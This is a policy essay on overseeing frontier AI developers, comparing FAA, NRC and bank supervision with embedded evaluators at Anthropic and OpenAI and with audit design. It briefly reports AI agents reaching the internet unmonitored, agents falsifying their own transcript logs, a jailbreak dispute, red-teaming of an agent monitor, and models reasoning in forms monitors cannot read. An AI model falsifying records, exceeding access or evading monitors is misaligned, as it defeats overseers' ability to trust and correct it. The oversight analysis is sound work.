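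De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. The review would have to end in one of a few listed decisions, such as release with conditions or a limited delay. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by not answering. The deadline would not be of much use, though, unless it covered the period when only trusted partners have the model. OpenAI's 13-day delay fell in that period, and the 30-day limit in the order would not have limited it.

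Allowing release by default when the review deadline passes is also dangerous, because an understaffed agency could run out of time and let a risky model through. Companies could make this more likely by submitting a model late or withholding the version without safeguards. The review period should therefore start only when reviewers have everything they need. The order's maximum of 30 calendar days contains about 20 working days, enough to meet the European code of practice, so it would be adequate if agencies got all of it.

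The easiest fix would be to publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access, with no published rules for eligibility. Early access is worth a lot of money, and a government that grants it in secret can reward its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting a new model before an election while the other does not. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders currently cannot rule it out.

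The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, write criteria based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a water company could then see whether it qualified. The government might have good reason to withhold the partners' names, because each has access to a powerful hacking tool and would be an attractive target. It could still publish the criteria and how many organisations of each kind had met them.

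The federation's other proposal concerns the NSA, whose director helps set the standard and also makes the final decision on covered models, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The federation suggests that federally funded research and development centres assess the models, while federal agencies still make the final decision. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private non-profit or university-run institutions that work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure facilities and cyber expertise, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on AI developers for money.

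In June, such an assessor might have established within days whether the Fable jailbreak let users do anything that GPT-5.5 did not, which was the main factual dispute. But it would be much more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to appoint the assessors. A centre that depends on the department for contracts may catch a technical error in the NSA's work but still be reluctant to contradict the NSA's director on a politically sensitive model. And if the assessor's report stays classified, it improves the government's decision but the public learns nothing from it.

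De Mooy's last two questions address that problem more directly. A developer would get written reasons, with only narrow redactions for security, and could appeal to a different authority. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction, and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. None of this would reveal a test question. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, readers might guess which model a figure referred to, but this is a minor drawback, since a restriction as large as the one on Fable becomes obvious within hours anyway.

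If the reviewers failed to report, De Mooy would require them to notify Congress or an inspector general, and their authority would eventually lapse. A president could put these rules in a new order but could also quickly revoke them, so only a statute would secure them. Several bills now before Congress would provide one.

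## Inspectors inside companies in aviation, nuclear power and banking

The government reviews of AI models described so far depend on what a company agrees to submit. In aviation, nuclear power and banking, people acting for the government work inside companies or regularly examine them, and the companies can't turn them away. Some proposals for AI borrow from these industries. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators could work permanently in AI developers' offices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might one day have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already submit safety cases for their reactors. The next section covers promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators.

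The main danger of such arrangements is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribes. An inspector may hope for a job at the company, rely on its engineers to explain its products, or come to like the people there. The inspector's superiors may also want to spare a company that matters to the economy. Inspectors who work inside a company see more than outsiders do, but they are more exposed to these influences.

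### Boeing employees who certify for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American aircraft design as safe before anyone can sell the aircraft in the United States. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives two reasons for this: the FAA has too few people to check everything, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

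At Boeing, about 1,500 employees known as authorised representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays and supervises them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, including about two dozen engineers, only six of them senior.

The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a program that delegates authority to a whole company, and an experienced company such as Boeing picks the representatives itself. Boeing managers and advisers then stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would have fewer questions to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought the new system lacked that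 check.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. It delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the plane. It initially kept responsibility for safety documents on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, but later delegated that too.

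### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS until the pilots lost control. The committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and found four matters that authorised representatives knew about but, as far as the staff could establish, did not report to the FAA:

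- In 2013 a representative agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds.
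- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, both of which contributed to the crashes.
- One representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes with a broken alert, which should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed.

Some of this silence was within the rules, which did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about the simulator result. The representatives' job was to confirm that the design met specific requirements, and they could do it correctly without the FAA learning of a deadly flaw. An AI law that only required company staff to certify compliance would have the same weakness.

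The FAA also had poor internal communication. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two former heads of the 737 MAX program told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In a later survey of FAA staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the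 staff responded, so the survey may overstate how unhappy they were.

The committee's staff blamed regulatory capture in a report written by one party, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached compatible findings in 2021. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reports that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The summary published by HSToday adds that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure its representatives were adequately independent.

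Regulatory capture probably explains only part of the failure. It is the natural explanation when an agency's managers side with a company against their own specialists. But an honest agency with six senior engineers could also have missed the significance of MCAS, especially when Boeing played down its novelty. Hiring more engineers helps an overstretched agency but does little if managers ignore the engineers they already have.

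Delegation has a good safety record apart from the crashes. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. The committee's staff argue that this success made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The final version kept delegation to companies, as Flying's *Briefing March 2021* (2021) noted, but gave the representatives more protection from their employers. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the Act made it unlawful to put undue pressure on them or assign them work unrelated to certification. Supervisors who interfere can face civil penalties. Congress also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to speed up certification by making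 full use of delegation.

The Act gave the FAA a larger role in approving the people who certify on its behalf, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The FAA must also appoint safety advisers to improve its communication with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. These changes should make it easier for a worried engineer to reach the regulator.

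The U.S. *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) also created a 24-member panel to review companies, such as Boeing, that certify their own large passenger planes. If a majority agreed, the panel could enter a company's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. The FAA had to publish the panel's report, including any dissents, within five days of receiving it, and later explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation. If the panel and a company disagreed about what to keep secret, an FAA employee who was not a political appointee would decide. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself what to keep secret when outside investigators reported on the Hugging Face attack.

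The panel needed 18 votes to make a recommendation, and eight of its 24 seats went to airline employees and representatives of companies with delegated powers. Those eight could block any recommendation by voting together, although the other members could still publish their dissent.

The Act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain FAA engineers and other experts. That is nearly three times CAISI's regular budget.

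### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, at every American nuclear power plant. As of December 2022, each plant had at least two, and the NRC had about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

A trial of resident inspectors began in 1974 under the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, and the NRC launched the full program in 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to LegiStorm's *Is It Working*, a summary of a federal audit of the program. A resident inspector can visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and check whether the plant has fixed earlier problems. Employees can also bring safety concerns directly to the inspector.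 If something goes wrong, the inspector gives the NRC its first independent account.

Federal regulations require a nuclear plant to provide office space for NRC inspectors, with 250 square feet as a guide, while the NRC brings its own furniture and communications equipment. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the plant to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed the security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. This makes it harder for staff to behave well only during an inspection, which is also a worry with AI developers.

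Resident inspectors usually live near the plants they inspect, so they could easily become friends with the people they are supposed to check. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. No inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years.

An inspector who finds a serious problem raises it with the plant's operators and reports it to NRC managers, who decide whether to take enforcement action. The NRC also posts inspection findings on its website, each coded green, white, yellow or red in order of increasing safety significance. Local residents can therefore compare their plant with others without understanding reactor engineering. Publication also protects against regulatory capture, because a lenient inspector leaves a record that others can check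 against later events.

Inspectors placed inside a company need training on the specific systems it uses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a new inspector who had done well in training on one of two reactor types. The NRC then sent the inspector to a plant with the other type, although a course on that type was running at the same time. If the NRC can make this mistake with two long-established reactor designs, an AI regulator will find it harder to match inspectors to systems that change every few months.

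### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners have broader access to records than most regulators. Federal law lets them inspect a bank's books, including confidential loan files and internal risk reports, and question its officers under oath. Regulators assign teams of examiners to monitor large banks all year.

Most of what bank examiners find is confidential by law. If they announced that a bank was short of cash, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Bank files also contain customers' private information, and managers may speak more openly if their words stay private. The Freedom of Information Act therefore exempts examination reports from disclosure, and the rules of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, forbid banks from publishing their own reports. The public sees formal orders and penalties but usually not the warnings that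 come before them.

The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology companies and collapsed in March 2023. In a review of the failure published on 28 April, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew. When supervisors did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

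Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of information about its problems. The bank had failed its own tests of whether it could raise enough cash in a crisis. When it failed, it had 31 open safety warnings from supervisors, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, who led its review of the failure, said that supervisors "delayed action to gather more evidence", as quoted in American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023) describes a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers.

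According to KQED, the review also found that rule changes in 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision had let the bank's problems worsen. Barr had a reason to favour this explanation, because his predecessor had overseen the changes. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog called the conclusions about weakened supervision the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. The 31 open warnings are firmer evidence, since they show supervisors knew of many problems and had not got them fixed, whatever the reason.

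The Fed released more than two dozen confidential documents with its review, including letters to the bank and examination results. Depositors and taxpayers could then judge the supervisors' work, but only after the bank had failed. Publishing the documents earlier might have put pressure on the bank and its supervisors, or might just have made the bank collapse sooner.

This dilemma is much milder in AI. Depositors can destroy a bank by withdrawing their money, but a model does not become more dangerous because customers stop using it. An AI regulator would still have to protect trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but it would have less reason than a bank supervisor to hide that a company had, say, 31 unresolved safety warnings.

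### Safeguards against capture

The three industries try to prevent capture in different ways, partly because their inspectors have different employers.

| | Authorised representatives at Boeing | Resident nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | The NRC | The Fed or another banking agency |
| What the public sees | Mainly the FAA's decision to certify | Inspection findings, with colour ratings | Formal orders, but usually not examination findings |
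| Main safeguards | Penalties for supervisors who interfere; FAA approval of representatives; FAA safety advisers | Seven-year limit; disclosure of relationships; limits on socialising; published findings | One-year wait before senior examiners can work for a bank they examined |
| Remaining weakness | The company still controls pay and promotion | Rotation loses knowledge of a particular plant | Outsiders can't easily see when supervisors are too lenient |

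None of these safeguards would have been enough for Silicon Valley Bank. Making examiners wait before they take a job at a bank removes one motive for leniency, but it does not make a cautious examiner willing to confront a successful company. Barr wanted a culture that "empowers supervisors to act in the face of uncertainty". Such a culture is hard to legislate, but an agency can support it by defending staff who act early and turn out to be wrong.

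### How far the comparison with AI holds

At AI companies, as at Boeing, the specialist knowledge is inside the company. An AI inspector would need the developer's engineers to explain how they trained a model, what permissions it had and which test results looked odd. Boeing staff noticed several of the 737 MAX's problems years before the crashes, and the FAA might have learned about them by talking to those staff directly. In May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet. An inspector with an office in the building and the right to talk to any engineer might have heard about it.

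The comparison with AI is weaker on standards. The FAA has detailed rules for passenger planes, and a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum. When an aircraft has features that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" meant to provide an equivalent level of safety. Elias notes that the agency has relied on these more as flight controls have become more automated. Nearly every requirement for a frontier model would be a special condition, with no established level of safety to match.

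*From Principles to Rules* accepts this problem and proposes starting with broad duties, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", while regulators closely monitor how developers carry them out. This is reasonable when nobody can write good detailed rules. But inspectors would have the very difficult job of deciding what is acceptable while the company's experts argued that its existing practice was good enough. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had far clearer standards and still waited for more evidence.

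AI also changes much faster than these industries. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was a revision of the same basic plane. A nuclear inspector may spend seven years with the same reactor. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's leading language model was GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs. This is a good reason to have inspectors on site, since a model could be released and retired between annual visits. But inspectors' training would also soon be out of date. The NRC requires refresher courses every three years, which would be far too seldom for AI.

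Qualified inspectors would be hard to recruit, even though few would be needed. Two at each of six frontier developers would be 12 people, fewer than a tenth of the NRC's resident inspectors, but most people with the right skills already work for the developers or could earn much more there. A strict ban on moving between regulator and industry would reduce the risk of regulatory capture but also discourage many of the best candidates. CAISI has already lost one director because he had worked for Anthropic. Requiring inspectors to disclose their financial interests and wait before returning to a company would probably be better than excluding former employees altogether.

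AI inspectors would also need a way to act on what they found. The FAA can refuse to certify a plane and the NRC can shut down a reactor, but no American agency has a general power to license frontier models. Even with such a power, an inspector who had to prove that a model was dangerous before intervening might wait as long as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did. Congress or a regulator could reduce the delay by deciding in advance which findings require action. For example, a rule might require a company to stop testing a model's hacking ability whenever its monitoring is off. An inspector could enforce that rule without first determining how dangerous the model was.

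## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to a company's staff, systems and records. These evaluators enter only by agreement, unlike nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter the companies they check. Anthropic and OpenAI offer evaluators rather different terms.

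### From promise to contract

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes this as a commitment to permanent, employee-level access and notes that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Amodei also wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

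Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

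The fear of leaks has some basis. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a ban on working at two companies would have drawbacks if it covered whole organisations. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and few other groups can do this work. An evaluator confined to one company also couldn't tell whether a problem there was common across the industry.

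### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement that comes fairly close to Amodei's promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, meaning the design of the neural network.

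Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, and that the company compared the arrangement to bank supervision. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose its examiners or turn them away.

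Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Those in the middle tier will get less access than METR but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Until then, SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval to publish even a finding that Anthropic had underestimated the danger of biological weapons.

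The ban on seeing model architecture may turn out to be the most important limit on METR. Evaluators rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. Information about the architecture would then be relevant to assessing risk, as well as being a valuable trade secret. METR could still test whether the written reasoning matches what the model does, but it might learn of a change in architecture only after the model had become harder to monitor.

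### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four are research organisations that study how AI models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
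- Goodfire will analyse models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it finds.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

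Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail, which makes the pilot the best case to compare with METR's access at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as the company's risk staff have | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
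| Requests for more | Fixed exclusions, including architecture | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Payment | METR takes no fee for risk assessments | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

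The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is serious because outsiders have no other way to examine those models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Neither Reuters, in its account of METR's agreement, nor Transluce, in its summary of its terms, says who can end the arrangement early. No statute requires either company to admit these evaluators, so the company can probably end the arrangement by withdrawing access or declining to renew it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can't stop anything and can only ask, warn or publish.

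Critics said OpenAI had offered much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

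OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In some cases its assessors will see source code, training data and unfinished models, far more than ordinary outside testers get. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and accepts that the program may well satisfy the White House Accord, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He seems right about both the Accord and the pledge, which suggests that the Accord demands little.

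Narrow access can still produce useful results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October, six weeks before it named its assessors. Two of them say the reason was their contacts with outside evaluators.

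Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, a reason it gave him only verbally. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

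OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model architectures to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with that person. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

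The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but careful people also use them for ordinary conversations. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information publicly without giving it away, though that would not have prevented it from telling the three in writing what it was. It is also possible that the three shared information they thought METR or others needed but OpenAI considered secret.

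The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but this has not happened, since METR is one of the four assessors. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders, which is harder to check. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they warned of a chilling effect, and Balesni said that former colleagues worried about searches of their phones. Engineers who do not know which conversations are permitted will probably have fewer of them, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

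A written list of the subjects that staff may not discuss with evaluators would help. Anthropic's staff know that they may discuss anything with METR except architecture and a few other categories. At OpenAI, Apollo must check whether the company has approved a particular person before a conversation can go far, which gives the company a record of who wanted to talk. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter that asks companies to protect people from retaliation and to give evaluators broad access and control over their own findings.

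### What an audit examines beyond the model

Besides good access, evaluators need to know what to look for, and readers need to know how far to trust the results. Brundage and colleagues propose an audit design that covers both. Their auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

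For each risk, auditors would examine the company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Testing the model alone would not have revealed, for example, that OpenAI's monitoring was off before the Hugging Face breach.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At level 1, the best of current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can mainly speak about a particular system. The authors recommend this as a minimum for frontier AI.
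- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is yet feasible.

METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to assurance level 2, and Transluce's pilot looks closer to level 1. But access makes an assurance level possible without guaranteeing it. METR would still have to examine the whole company, which six people cannot do quickly.

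Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management periodically, review again after a major release or incident, and automatically monitor settings that change daily. If a company earned a certificate in January and gave an agent new permissions in March, the certificate would no longer cover that agent.

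### One claim at two levels

Suppose a company claims that none of its internal AI agents started a training run last quarter without a human's approval. Such a claim shows why the higher levels require so much more evidence.

At a low level, the auditor reads the company's policy, asks the responsible manager how approvals work and watches an agent try and fail to start a run without approval. The company also supplies 100 log entries, all with approvals attached. The auditor can then report that the control worked when tested and that the documents supported the company's claim. But the company chose the entries and the agent, so the auditor has learned little about other entries or agents.

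Choosing the entries at random would be better but might not be enough. If agents started 10,000 runs and 20 of them lacked approval, a random sample of 100 would miss all 20 about 82% of the time. The auditor would need to check roughly 1,400 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

At a high level, the auditor would check every run. This requires a list of runs that does not rely on the approval system, which may have no record of unapproved runs. The auditor could build the list from records of which chips were busy and when, then match each period of use to a run and each run to an approval. The auditor could tell whether people read what they approved by interviewing engineers privately and checking timestamps for approvals made too quickly for a real review, such as 50 in a minute.

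The auditor would also need to know that nobody had altered the records. In July some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, so logs that an agent can edit are weak evidence of what that agent did. To rule out deception by the company as well, the auditor would need proof that the company had no undeclared chips, perhaps from purchase records, electricity use and tamper-resistant measurements by the hardware itself. This step is the hardest, which helps explain why the highest level is still a research goal.

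A level 1 audit is still worth having because it can catch a control that does not work at all, and it puts the company's claim in writing. But customers may read "audited" and wrongly assume the auditor checked everything.

### Who should do the auditing?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to audit AI companies under a public supervisor. They argue that companies should not be "grading their own homework", but that governments alone may lack the expertise, staff and speed. The supervisor would be a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards.

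CAISI's troubles in 2026 give the argument some support. But many of them came from political interference, and a supervisor whose standards need government approval would be exposed to that too. The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work under such a system. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it would also subject those organisations, as auditors, to strict supervision.

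### Enron's auditor

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after using partnerships and accounting tricks to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that annual fees might reach $100 million, and kept it. When Enron complained about an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

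Financial auditing has a client-pays problem. Investors need the auditor to be strict, but the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can give way just by resolving each doubtful question in the client's favour, without taking a bribe or telling an outright lie.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its standards. The Act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

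Clients still pay their auditors, however, and supervision has sometimes failed. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It used the lists to improve its paperwork before the inspections, and in 2019 agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. A supervisor of AI auditors would also need to guard its inspection plans carefully, because it would hire from the same small group of specialists as the auditors.

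Some AI evaluators have arrangements with developers that the 2002 Act would restrict in accounting. Goodfire is to help OpenAI correct problems in training and also publish findings about OpenAI's models, so it may end up assessing its own corrections. Anthropic pays for embedded evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on its Claude models. These arrangements don't show that the evaluators do bad work, but they are good reasons to publish all the financial ties between a developer and its evaluator.

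### METR's money

METR avoids the simplest form of the client-pays problem because donors fund it. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers supply model access and tokens. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because donors may pay commitments over several years. Even so, the pledges are worth about seven times CAISI's regular annual budget.

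With that money METR can afford to refuse fees, but it still needs companies to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR has acknowledged holding back some unflattering claims, partly to preserve its relations with companies. Donors cannot solve this problem, because access has to be granted by the developer or required by law.

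Donors can also have interests of their own. A foundation may want research on catastrophic risks and care less about discrimination or consumer fraud, and a wealthy donor may own shares in a developer. METR could publish its donors' names and any shares they hold in developers, but readers would have to judge how much those interests mattered.

### Ways to pay and appoint auditors

| Source of money | Existing example | Who can cut it off |
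|---|---|---|
| Company fees | Anthropic's payments for Faculty's work | The company under review |
| Industry levy | The PCAOB's own budget, from compulsory fees based mainly on listed companies' market value | Congress, or the agency that approves the levy |
| Philanthropy | METR | Donors |
| Public money | UK AISI and CAISI | The government |

Company fees are the quickest funding to arrange, and they make the business that creates the risk pay for checking it. Anthropic cited urgency as its reason for paying Faculty directly, and said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, warned in the CNBC article that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could begin "rubber-stamping" to keep their favour. Fathom proposes that governments license private verification organisations. Licensing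 could exclude incompetent evaluators, but companies could still choose the most lenient of those with a licence.

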